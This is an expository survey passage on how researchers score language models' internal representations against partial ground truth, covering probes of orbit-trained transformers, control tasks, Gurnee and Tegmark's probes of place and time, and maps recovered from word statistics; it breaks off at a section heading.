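# Partial ground truth for scoring language-model representations: geography, time, color and space

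## What a known law provides and what language offers instead

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. To get from the input words to a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal representations. Many researchers have studied what these numbers represent, such as whether the numbers computed for the word "Cairo" encode the city's position on the globe. To answer such a question, they need to score the numbers against ground truth, which is the correct values or structure, established independently of the model.

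A physical law such as Newton's provides the most complete ground truth, because it fixes the quantities in a system and how they depend on one another. No comparable law governs language, but some of the things language describes have structure that people have measured or set independently of any model: the latitude of a city, the year a person died, how alike two colors look, where the table stands in a described room, which box holds the apple. Such structure is partial ground truth, because it gives the right answer for some variables in a domain but does not allow every check that a law does.

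### A network trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planets. Each simulated solar system had one star and up to ten planets, with orbits chosen to resemble those of known exoplanets. The researchers recorded the positions at regular intervals to make a sequence of 1,000 observations, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network was trained to predict the next bin, as a language model predicts the next word. It had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million sequences, about 20 billion tokens (the units a model takes in one at a time).

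On solar systems outside the training data, the model's predictions had an R², the share of variance they account for, above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from repeating the planet's last position.

Kepler could also predict orbits very well, using the geometry of ellipses without any notion of force. Newton's law gives the force between planet and star as F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To test whether the network had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a small new task, to output the force at each point of an orbit. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, and it predicted the rest badly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force across thousands of simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression,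 a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the results. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't include distance.

A failure like this could be the fault of the method, so the researchers ran a second predictor through the same steps. This "oracle" was very simple, but they gave it the true masses, positions and velocities. The regression then returned Newton's law in all five samples.

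Without Newton's law, most of this verdict would have been impossible. Five formulas for five samples would still look suspicious, since a law of nature should not change from one sample to the next. But nobody could have shown that all five were wrong or measured how far off the forces were, and the oracle would have had no law to recover. Vafa and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that the analyst has to specify the "world model", the state and rules supposed to lie behind the data, before testing a network against it.

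### Linear probes, and a dispute about the orbits

Linear probing is more common than fine-tuning and, unlike fine-tuning, leaves the network's weights fixed. For every token, each layer of a transformer computes an activation, which is a vector of numbers. Researchers usually take this vector from the residual stream, the running sum that layers read from and add to. They then train a linear probe, a separate small model, to predict some external quantity as a weighted sum of the activation's entries.

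Suppose that an activation held only two numbers, a and b (in the orbit network it holds 768), and that a researcher had fitted a probe for latitude on a large set of cities and arrived at 20a + 10b. Here is how it might do on four cities it had not met, with invented activations and rounded latitudes:

| City | Activation (a, b) | True latitude | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | (2.5, 0.5) | 60 | 55 |
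| Madrid | (1.5, 1.5) | 40 | 45 |
| Cairo | (1.0, 0.5) | 30 | 25 |
| Caracas | (0.5, 0.5) | 10 | 15 |

R² compares the probe's squared errors with those from always answering with the average. The average latitude is 35, and always answering 35 gives squared errors of 625, 25, 25 and 625, or 1,300 in all. The probe is off by 5 degrees each time, so its squared errors total 100 and R² = 1 − 100/1,300, or about 0.92. Always answering with the average scores 0. R² can also be negative, and a probe that gave the four latitudes in reverse order would score −3.

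A cruder probe that only separates European cities from the others predicts a latitude of 50 for both Helsinki and Madrid and 20 for both Cairo and Caracas. Its R² is still 0.69, which shows that very coarse information can produce a respectable R².

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a probe of this kind to re-examine the orbit case. They repeated the experiment, froze the network after its training on trajectories and fitted a linear probe for the force. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91. When they instead fine-tuned the whole network, as Vafa and colleagues had, the correlation was 0.05. The same kind of probe applied to the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the network had contributed to the higher score. They argue that fine-tuning erased the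 network's encoding of speed and distance, which it was supposed to measure, because the fine-tuning data were so narrow, with every star having the same mass.

That explanation fits the test on our own solar system, which has one star, but it fits the five strange formulas less well because those came from simulated systems whose stars varied tenfold in mass. The frozen network also did not yield Newton's law outright. The symbolic regression found a 1/r² term plus a leftover expression in distance and star mass, which Internò and colleagues call an approximation.

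A third group examined how the network represents position. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) took the trained network that Vafa's group had released and fitted linear probes to its token embeddings, the vectors it assigns to the coordinate bins. The probes recovered each coordinate with an R² of about 0.86. The group argues that a network that represents position this roughly cannot compute r accurately, let alone the force. They then trained their own networks on a simplified version of the problem with continuous coordinates. When the context contained only the last two positions, a probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999). When it contained a hundred, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and about 0.998 for the parameters of the ellipse. The network with the longer context was closer to Kepler's description of the orbit, and it also made better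 predictions.

These findings are closer than they sound. A correlation of 0.91 leaves about 17% of the variance in the force unexplained, which is roughly what one would expect if the network carries an imprecise version of the right quantity. Little of the dispute concerns the standard, since all three groups can compute the true force at any point. They disagree mainly about how to measure what the network represents.

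### Five jobs that Newton's law does

In the orbit case, the law supplied correct values, a correct form, a rule linking the values, new cases on demand, and a target that shortcuts do not reach. Partial ground truth tends to come with only some of these, so they are worth separating.

Most obviously, a known law provides values. The force on a planet at a given place and moment has one correct value, which a researcher can calculate to as many digits as the comparison needs. Every item has an answer that doesn't depend on who is asked.

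A known law also determines what form a correct description can take. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of an orbit consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Rotating the axes or switching from kilometers to miles changes the numbers but not the physics, so a researcher can declare those transformations harmless in advance and count any other difference as an error. Without such a declaration, a failed probe is hard to interpret. One example comes from models that play the board game Othello, where the rules fix the exact state of the board after every move. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that linear probes recovered the board poorly from such a model, while non-linear probes did well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the board was linearly readable all along, but with the squares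 labeled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

A known law also ties the values together. In Newton's law of gravitation, force is proportional to the star's mass and to the inverse square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. A network can match many positions and still get wrong what follows from them, as one with an R² above 0.9999 did. Few such rules connect the latitudes in a list. If a model puts Cairo ten degrees too far north, that error does not make its latitude for Madrid any less correct.

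A law can also generate unlimited new cases, including cases unlike anything in the training data. Internò and colleagues could vary the star's mass, the gravitational constant or the planet's starting velocity beyond the range the network had trained on, and use the law to calculate the right answers. A street map can similarly supply new test cases for a network trained on taxi routes. But researchers can't create new capital cities to test a language model, and text about the existing ones is all over the internet.

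A target that a network can't predict through a shortcut is the hardest thing to find, even in physics. Trajectories don't qualify because a network can continue an ellipse without representing any force. The force itself is a better target, and the researchers could choose it because they knew the law. Shortcuts are easy to miss when the target is poorly chosen. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models to output the board, the models often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

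Shortcuts are common in language. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may succeed because the activation encodes the word's identity, and most words belong mainly to one category. In the toy example, the continent alone gave a score of 0.69. The text itself can also provide a shortcut. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note that co-occurrence statistics, which count how often words appear near each other, already contain a rough linear model of things as varied as social structure and geography. If so, a map inside a language model may depend little on the model's own computation, so careful studies also run their probes on static word embeddings, which are fixed vectors learned from the same neighboring words.

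### What a probe can and cannot show

Even a perfect probe score, free of shortcuts, shows only that a researcher can decode the quantity from the activations, not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical activation in two halves, where one half contains a complete model of the world and the later layers take input only from the other. A probe would recover the world model without error, but deleting that model would not change the output.

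*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that how well a probe can recover information from a layer may not match how much the model's answer depends on it there. The paper examined vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the tokens that covered the objects, yet replacing those activations with others had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the replacement flipped the answer, although probes recovered little information about the count there.

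So the test for use has to be an intervention, which deliberately changes the activations to see whether the output changes as predicted. One kind of intervention removes the information a probe relies on and measures how the model behaves without it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that Elazar and colleagues used this method in 2021 and found that a property's probe accuracy need not track how much the property matters to the model's task. A known law helps here as well, because it supplies the prediction. If a researcher could double the represented distance inside the orbit network, Newton's law would give the expected force output. It is much less clear which sentence should change, and how, when the intervention alters a represented latitude.

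A separate worry is that a probe is itself a trained model, and with enough capacity it can learn the task on its own from almost any input that identifies the items. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to tag each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech labels. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so if "dog" drew the label for adverbs, it was always labeled an adverb. Because these labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which label. The proposed measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

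The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the control shows that the larger one could have scored nearly as high by memorizing, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changed how ELMo's layers compared. With a linear probe, the first layer gave slightly better tagging accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

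*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random label creates a rather trivial task, which a pure memorizer solves best and which does not resemble natural language. Some later studies shuffle the true labels instead. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes classify hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning as successes or failures. Because states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, one of its controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, so that position alone gives the real probe no advantage over the control.

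That refinement matters for maps because the original control does not carry over well to them. Random labels are learnable in tagging only because the same words appear in the training and test sentences. In a probing dataset of cities, each city typically appears once. If each city gets a random latitude, no probe can predict the latitudes of held-out cities, so the control score is at or below zero and the selectivity is at least as high as the real score. The selectivity then looks excellent but doesn't show whether the probe recovered a city's position or only its country. Shuffling latitudes among cities in the same country would be a sharper control, because the control score would then include whatever a probe can achieve by predicting the country's average latitude.

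### Four domains with partial ground truth

Four parts of language have attracted most of this kind of scoring, and each seems to offer a different selection from the list.

Atlases and biographical records give correct places and dates for nearly every item. But the set of items is fixed, and a probe can do well by identifying only the country or century and predicting its average, so researchers have to measure how much the probe recovers beyond that average.

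Color has a correct form, or something near it, in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space designed so that distance roughly matches perceived difference. Researchers can compare a model's representations of color words with this space, ignoring differences in rotation and scale. It remains unclear whether a good match reflects how colors look or only which words appear near color words in text.

A text can describe a layout, such as a room in which the lamp is left of the table and the table is left of the door. Such layouts seem to offer exact values, new cases whenever they are needed, and a linking rule (here, that the lamp must be left of the door), provided that a model cannot get the answers from the direction words alone.

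Entity states, such as what each box contains after a character moves an apple from one to another, also have exact values, a simple update rule and unlimited new cases. But nothing determines what form their representation should take, and a model might get the state right using only the last sentence that mentions the box.

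## Reading latitude, longitude and dates from the names of places and people

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) tested whether a model trained only on text encodes where places are and when people lived. Several later studies reuse its data or its probe, and much of the argument over what a successful probe proves began with its results.

### Six lists of names and one regression

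Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names with known positions or dates. The world list came from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and covers cities, lakes, buildings and other places whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020. The US list adds counties, zip codes and colleges. The New York list consists of schools, churches, bridges and other sites that the city government tracks. The three lists for time contain up to 350 of the most famous people who died in each decade from 1000 BC to AD 2000; songs, films and books released since 1950; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

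They ran every name through a language model and saved the activation at the name's last token in each layer. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole name. At "Los", for example, the model can't yet distinguish Los Angeles from Los Alamos. Most of the experiments used Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The published version of the paper also covers Pythia, a family of smaller open models.

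The probe is a ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Let A be a table with one row per name and one column per entry of the activation (8,192 columns for the largest model), and let Y be the table of true coordinates or dates. The regression looks for the weights W that minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a regression with thousands of weights could fit chance patterns in the training names. The best weights have an exact formula, Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix, and the prediction for a new name is its activation multiplied by Ŵ. The researchers chose λ by predicting each training name's coordinates or date from a regression fitted to all the other names.

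These are the R² values on names outside the training data, read from a layer 60% of the way through the model:

| Dataset | Names | Probe predicts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Llama-2-70B, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
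| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Art and entertainment | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

An R² of 0.911 means the typical error is about 30% of the standard deviation of the true values. If the headlines were spread evenly over the decade, their R² of 0.746 would correspond to a typical error of about a year and a half. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected the weak result for New York because few of its schools and bridges are famous. In all six datasets the scores rose through the first half of the model's layers and then leveled off.

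### What the robustness checks rule out

A linear probe can miss information that activations encode nonlinearly, as happened at first with the Othello board. So the researchers also trained a nonlinear probe, a small network with 256 hidden units. It didn't improve R² by more than 0.02 on any dataset or model, and it sometimes did clearly worse. The linear probe can therefore read nearly all the information about place and time that this more flexible probe can.

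They then varied the text before each name. Asking for the latitude and longitude or hinting that the place was in New York made almost no difference to the 70B model's scores, so the model retrieves a location even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than the researchers had expected, and writing the name in capitals had a somewhat smaller effect. Context can therefore disturb the representation, which could not happen with a static word embedding. For headlines, adding a period and reading the activation at the period raised the score, perhaps because the model collects a summary of the sentence there.

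For the next checks, Gurnee and Tegmark used their own measure, proximity error, because plain distance doesn't account for how crowded a region is. A miss of 500 kilometers matters more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. A place's proximity error is the fraction of all the probe's predictions that fall closer to the place's true position than the prediction for that place does. If the probe makes 1,000 predictions and 71 of them fall closer to Cairo's true position than the prediction for Cairo does, Cairo's proximity error is 0.071. Perfect predictions give 0 and random ones average 0.5.

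Gurnee and Tegmark used this measure to test whether a single map covers different kinds of place. A probe trained on a mixed list might be adding up unrelated signals, such as one for the latitude of cities and another for the latitude of lakes. They therefore left one kind of entity out of the training data and tested the probe on it. With the 70B model, the error for world places rose from 0.113 to 0.147, and the error for historical figures stayed at 0.149, which makes separate signals unlikely. The error for entertainment rose more, from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still put the omitted kind of work in roughly the right order, so Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that it shifted the whole group earlier or later, since songs, films and books are not equally common in every period.

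The last check used smaller probes, which have less capacity to memorize. Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which activations vary most. The researchers trained new probes on those directions alone, with a hundredth to a thousandth of the weights. As they added directions, the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the predictions, rose much faster than R². They concluded that the order from south to north, or from early to late, is a prominent part of the activations, and that the probe needs its other weights to convert this order into degrees or years. But places in different countries differ in other ways too, so a few prominent directions might separate countries or continents without representing position.

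### A map made of country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility themselves. Suppose the model represents only which country each place is in, with one number that is 1 for places in Finland and 0 for all others, another for Egypt, and so on. A regression trained on true latitudes can give the Finland number a weight of 64 and the Egypt number a weight of 27, roughly the average latitudes of the two countries. The probe then puts every place at the center of its country. The result looks like a map, but its geometry comes entirely from the probe's weights, which were fitted to true coordinates.

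Like the probe that only separated European cities from the others, such a probe can score well. The only error left is the variation inside countries, so

R² = 1 − (variance within countries) / (total variance)

If latitudes had a standard deviation of 25 degrees worldwide and 6 degrees within a typical country (invented figures), a model with no map would score 1 − 36/625, or 0.94, which is higher than the 0.911 in the table.

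Country and state labels are easy to get from the names. About a quarter of the names in the world list originally ended in a state or province, such as "Dallas County, Iowa". The researchers turned these around, to "Iowa's Dallas County", to avoid probing on the name of a state. But the model still processes "Iowa" before it reaches the last token.

Gurnee and Tegmark's main test of the worry was a group holdout, which leaves an entire country out of the probe's training data and then asks the probe to place it. Under the pure membership hypothesis the outcome is easy to work out. With Finland left out, the Finland number is 0 for every place in training, so the penalty drives its weight to 0. Finnish towns then get the same default prediction as a place about which the probe has no information. The researchers repeated the procedure for each country and for comparable groups in the other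 datasets. These are the average proximity errors for Llama-2-70B:

| Dataset | Group left out | Error with the group in training | Error with the group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | one country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | one state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | one borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | one century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Art and entertainment | one decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
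| Headlines | one year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for countries more than doubled but stayed far below the 0.5 expected from random predictions. In the researchers' plots, the missing countries tended to lie in the right direction but not at the right spot. They call this weak evidence that the probe reads something the model has learned and memorizes only the conversion from the model's coordinates to human ones.

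This evidence is indeed weak. The test counts against labels that follow national borders exactly, but Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of other labels could produce the same result. If the model has a number for "Nordic", a probe trained on Sweden and Norway will put Finnish towns somewhere in the north of Europe. That is much better than a random guess, and it doesn't require a map in the model. Comparing model sizes doesn't strengthen the case for a map either. From the 7B to the 70B model, the world R² rose from 0.881 to 0.911, but the error on countries left out of the probe's training data hardly changed (0.170, 0.156 and 0.164 for the three sizes). One would expect that error to fall if larger models had a better map.

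The probe for New York performed close to chance when a borough was left out of its training data. Performance on the timelines barely dropped, but this test is much easier on a line, because a missing decade usually has neighbors on both sides. A probe trained on songs from the 1970s and 1990s only has to place those from the 1980s somewhere between them.

### "Literal world models" and Marcus's objection

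The first preprint drew a stronger conclusion than these checks can support. Its abstract considered whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or a coherent model of the process that generates their data, and it argued for the second, claiming "literal world models". The version published in 2024 instead contrasts superficial statistics with "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world", and claims only that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". This claim is easier to defend because it requires only that spatial and temporal information be present in an organized form.

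Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, responded to the preprint in his newsletter. He largely accepted the results but rejected the inference, because "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". He pointed out that sentences about Texas often mention both Dallas and Austin, so a system that tracks which words go together will pick up some geography without having anything like a map. He added that researchers had extracted geography from text since at least 2009 with much simpler techniques. Gurnee and Tegmark cite this earlier work but note that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Marcus's argument has since gained support from *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which recovered a large share of the same signal from static embeddings.

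Marcus also quoted a more specific objection from an email by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The map in the preprint puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. Davis proposed asking the model how far one of those cities is from a city that the map places correctly. If the model uses the positions that the probe reads, its answer should reflect the map's error. Davis bet "very long odds" that it would not, and argued that such a result would be evidence that the model doesn't use the map.

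The cities placed in the ocean are weaker evidence than they seem, because a regression that minimizes squared error tends to compromise when a name is ambiguous. Boston could be in Massachusetts or Lincolnshire, and a probe that can't tell which one the text refers to minimizes its expected error by predicting a point between them, in the middle of the Atlantic. That point reflects the probe's uncertainty and doesn't imply that the model represents a city at sea. The distance question is a better test because it concerns how the model uses a position.

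Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that accurate decoding does not imply that the language model uses what the probe decodes. They "conjecture, but do not show" that these representations belong to a larger causal model used for inference. Their evidence of use comes from individual neurons that respond to place or date. Marcus has a stricter standard, since he thinks that something counts as a model only if it supports reliable answers to new questions.

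### Whether longitude wraps around

Samoa is a short distance east of Fiji, but in the coordinates that Gurnee and Tegmark used, Fiji lies at about 178 degrees and Samoa at about −172, which puts them 350 degrees apart. Davis also took this as a fault of the model's map, which treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 and does not join up at the ends.

The straight line comes from the target the researchers chose. A linear probe trained on numbers from −180 to 180 will return numbers on that scale whether or not the activations contain a loop. To look for a loop, researchers could instead train the probe to predict the cosine and sine of the longitude, which place each longitude on a circle where Fiji and Samoa are close together. Accurate predictions for places on both sides of the 180th meridian would at least show that a circular arrangement can be read from the activations.

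Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, tested the wraparound differently, without training a probe. They used embedding models, which turn an entire text into one vector. They took a few pairs of texts from opposite ends of a scale, such as an eastern and a western place, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair and added up the differences. The sum defines an axis, and any other text's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and that axis. With only two pairs and a Google embedding model, this method ordered famous places from west to east with a Kendall's τ of 0.795. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so about 90% of the pairs of places were ordered correctly. For latitude, τ was 0.615.

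To test the longitude wraparound, Feuerstein and colleagues took the most-viewed towns and cities from Gurnee and Tegmark's world list and divided the globe into three arcs. τ was 0.788 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.451 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.848 from Tokyo to Manhattan. The last arc, which had the highest τ, crosses the Pacific, where longitude jumps from 180 to −180. They write that the model "may be capturing a circular representation of longitude", but they have not yet fitted a circle.

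Whether language models represent longitude as a circle remains open, because three arcs can each be in the right order without joining into a loop. The Pacific arc is also an easy test, because few large cities lie between its Asian and American ends, and the texts included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States". A model that only separates American countries from Asian ones would get many of the pairs right.

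The same method produced a clearer result for time. The researchers averaged the embeddings of each day's world news from May 2020 to October 2025 and built a time axis from early and late days. The axis ordered the days between its endpoints well but failed on days before or after them. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that it follows the changing subjects of the news rather than representing time in general. This matters for Gurnee and Tegmark's test on missing decades, because most of those decades lay inside the range of the training data. But news articles carry much more topical information than the name of a person or a song, so the earlier probes may not fail in the same way.

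### Model size and uneven errors

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, applied the same kind of probe to the world list across many smaller models. They could recover some coordinates even from tiny models, and R² rose with size within nearly every model family. But BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times as large.

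Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more features to use. To check whether this explained the trend, Godey and colleagues joined each activation to a copy of itself, which doubles its length without adding information. The scores went down slightly. But this control was unlikely to come out differently, because duplicating every column in a ridge regression only has the effect of halving λ. Comparing models on an equal number of principal components would be a stronger test.

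The researchers also found that the probe's errors shrank on every continent as models grew, but became less equal between countries. The Gini coefficient of the errors, a measure economists use for income inequality, rose with model size. It runs from 0, when all countries have the same error, toward 1, when a few countries have nearly all of it. It can rise while every country improves, if those with small errors improve proportionally more. Errors also tended to be lower for places in countries that the training text named often, although the correlation was mild. The population of the place itself made no difference.

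Godey and colleagues trace the inequality to the models' training text. The probe's training data may also contribute. The world list comes from English Wikipedia and, as Gurnee and Tegmark warn, is skewed toward English-speaking countries, so the regression has more examples from those countries and fits them more closely. Training a probe on equal numbers of places from each country would help separate the two causes.

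### Looking for geography without a probe

If the danger is that the probe draws the map, one remedy is to do without the probe. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, looked at each neuron of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model separately and asked whether it responded similarly to places that are close together. Geographers measure this with Moran's I:

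I = (n / Σwᵢⱼ) · Σwᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is the neuron's value for place i, x̄ is its average over all n places, and wᵢⱼ is large for pairs of places that are close together and small or zero for the rest. I is positive if neighboring places tend to have values on the same side of the average, and close to zero if the values are scattered at random over the map.

De Sabbata and colleagues used about 20,000 place names from the UK, Italy and four northeastern US states. Across three layers, 1,841 neurons (15%) had a statistically significant I of at least 0.3. But each prompt also included the region, as in "[place name], [province]", and the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in the prompt. Two towns in the same province therefore shared part of their input, which would produce some clustering even in a model with no information about the towns.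 The researchers expected this and put more weight on patterns that go beyond the regions in the prompt. For example, one neuron's values increased steadily from northern to southern Italy, though no prompt included "north" or "south". However, the model may be able to infer a town's rough position from north to south from the province name alone.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the group also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes activations as combinations of a larger set of features, most of them zero at any one time. One feature was high across all of southern Italy and low elsewhere. Only 67 of the 32,768 features passed the same threshold for clustering, and De Sabbata and colleagues interpret this as a sign that geographical information is sparse and diffuse. But more than 99.5% of the features were zero for every place name, so only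 about 155 were ever active, and the 67 are over 40% of those. Geography therefore seems to be prominent among the features that the autoencoder used, which is not very surprising when every input is a place name. A feature for "southern Italy" is also itself a label for a region, much like the ones Gurnee and Tegmark worried about.

### Probes of newer models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, checked four reported parallels between language models and brains in 17 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, including more recent ones such as Alibaba's Qwen3 series from 2025. Ridge probes recovered a linear world map from every model they tested. For the other three parallels, at least part of the conclusion depended on how the researchers measured them. The map is therefore a robust finding about what a probe can decode, but it doesn't resolve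 the question of country labels.

Language models' activations capture location much less well within a single city. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied three open models from 2025 and 2026 (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B) using locations and descriptions from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. They clustered the models' activations and plotted the clusters on a map. Before fine-tuning on the listings, the clusters were scattered almost at random. Afterward, nonlinear probes recovered coordinates with lower error from all three models, and some of the maps showed connected neighborhoods.

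Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that sufficiently large models might form detailed maps of individual cities, since their 70B model did much better on New York than the smaller ones. The scattered clusters are only limited evidence against that, because all three models have far fewer than 70 billion parameters, and a description of a rental apartment is a different input from the name of a famous bridge. The largest commercial models would be the natural ones to test, but nobody seems to have published a coordinate probe of them. Their developers keep the weights private, so outside researchers cannot read the activations.

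## How much of the map and the timeline word statistics already contain

Marcus objected to Gurnee and Tegmark's conclusion, arguing that any system that tracks which words go together will pick up some geography. Researchers can test this by building representations from word statistics alone and scoring them against the same map. Cognitive scientists did this years before anyone probed a large language model.

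### Maps drawn from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, drew a map of 50 large American cities from samples of three newspapers, each three to five million words long. They used latent semantic analysis, which counts how often every word occurs in every paragraph and compresses the counts into 300 numbers per word. Two cities get similar numbers if they appear among similar words, even if no paragraph mentions both. The researchers computed the similarity of every pair of cities and applied multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together on a plane.

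Unlike a probe, this procedure builds the map without using true coordinates. The researchers use them only afterward, to turn, stretch and shift the map to fit the real one as well as possible. The correlation between the fitted and true positions was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Even the best map accounts for only about 28% of the variance in the cities' positions. The method also can't distinguish north from south, because a map and its mirror image contain the same distances.

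Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, which could have made cities in the same state look alike. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis with a trillion words of web text, counting only how often each pair of city names occurred within five words of each other. The correlation was 0.32. They also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the cities on a nearly blank sheet. The students' average map correlated with the real one at 0.56, which was not significantly higher than the correlation for the newspapers. The students did do better when latitude and longitude were considered separately.

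The result also held in other languages. *The Chinese Route Argument* (Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai, 2012) obtained 0.57 for Chinese cities from Chinese books and 0.53 for Middle Eastern cities from Arabic texts, while random pairings of cities and positions averaged 0.13. *Grounding the Ungrounded* (Recchia and Louwerse, 2014) used the American newspapers again and obtained above 0.6 for all three by adjusting the settings, such as by leaving out the shortest documents.

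Recchia and Louwerse also gave the method the true coordinates of 1,283 other American places and located each of the 50 cities near the places most strongly associated with it in web text. The correlation rose to between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many neighbors they used. This version also used much more text, so the coordinates don't account for all of the improvement. But a probe gets the same kind of help from the thousands of true positions in its training data.

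In *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (2017), Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues fitted a linear map from word embeddings to the real positions of cities and measured how far off the results were. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe does essentially the same with a language model's activations, but Konkol and colleagues intended their method as a way to evaluate word embeddings.

### A map of a place that doesn't exist

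Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, applied the newspaper method to *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*. They found that the pattern of which cities occur together in the text predicts their longitude and latitude on the map of Middle-earth. They also asked people to estimate the cities' positions after either reading the text or memorizing a map. The two groups gave very similar estimates, but the text statistics predicted the readers' estimates better than the map group's.

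Everything known about where Middle-earth's cities lie comes from what Tolkien wrote and drew. Recovering a map of them from text therefore can't be evidence that a system has had contact with real terrain. It shows that the text's organization reflects the layout it describes, and the same is true of text about Ohio. Scoring a representation against an atlas measures how well it agrees with what people have written about places, which is mostly accurate for real places. A system trained on text may still have a map, since people who had only read the books could also place the cities.

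In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) investigated which feature of a text makes it possible to reconstruct a map from it. They invented maps of 20 cities and generated texts of 10,000 statements, such as "A is north of B" or "A is near to B". In half of the texts, every pair of cities came up equally often, and in the other half, nearby pairs came up more often. They then tried to rebuild the maps with four standard methods for representing words. When all pairs were equally frequent, 2 of 24 attempts produced a map that significantly matched the original, compared with 23 of 24 when nearby pairs were more frequent.

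Even the evenly sampled texts describe how every pair of cities is related, so a careful reader could roughly reconstruct the map from them. The standard methods mostly capture which names occur together and miss the relations the sentences describe. This fits the argument of *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* (2022) that producing a geographical map does not strictly require spatial computation. But Avery and colleagues also tested a different model, which stores every statement and compares cities only at retrieval, and it rebuilt the maps from the evenly sampled texts. Static embeddings therefore give a lower bound on the geography in a text, and a language model may well learn from the information they miss.

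### The same lists with averaged word vectors

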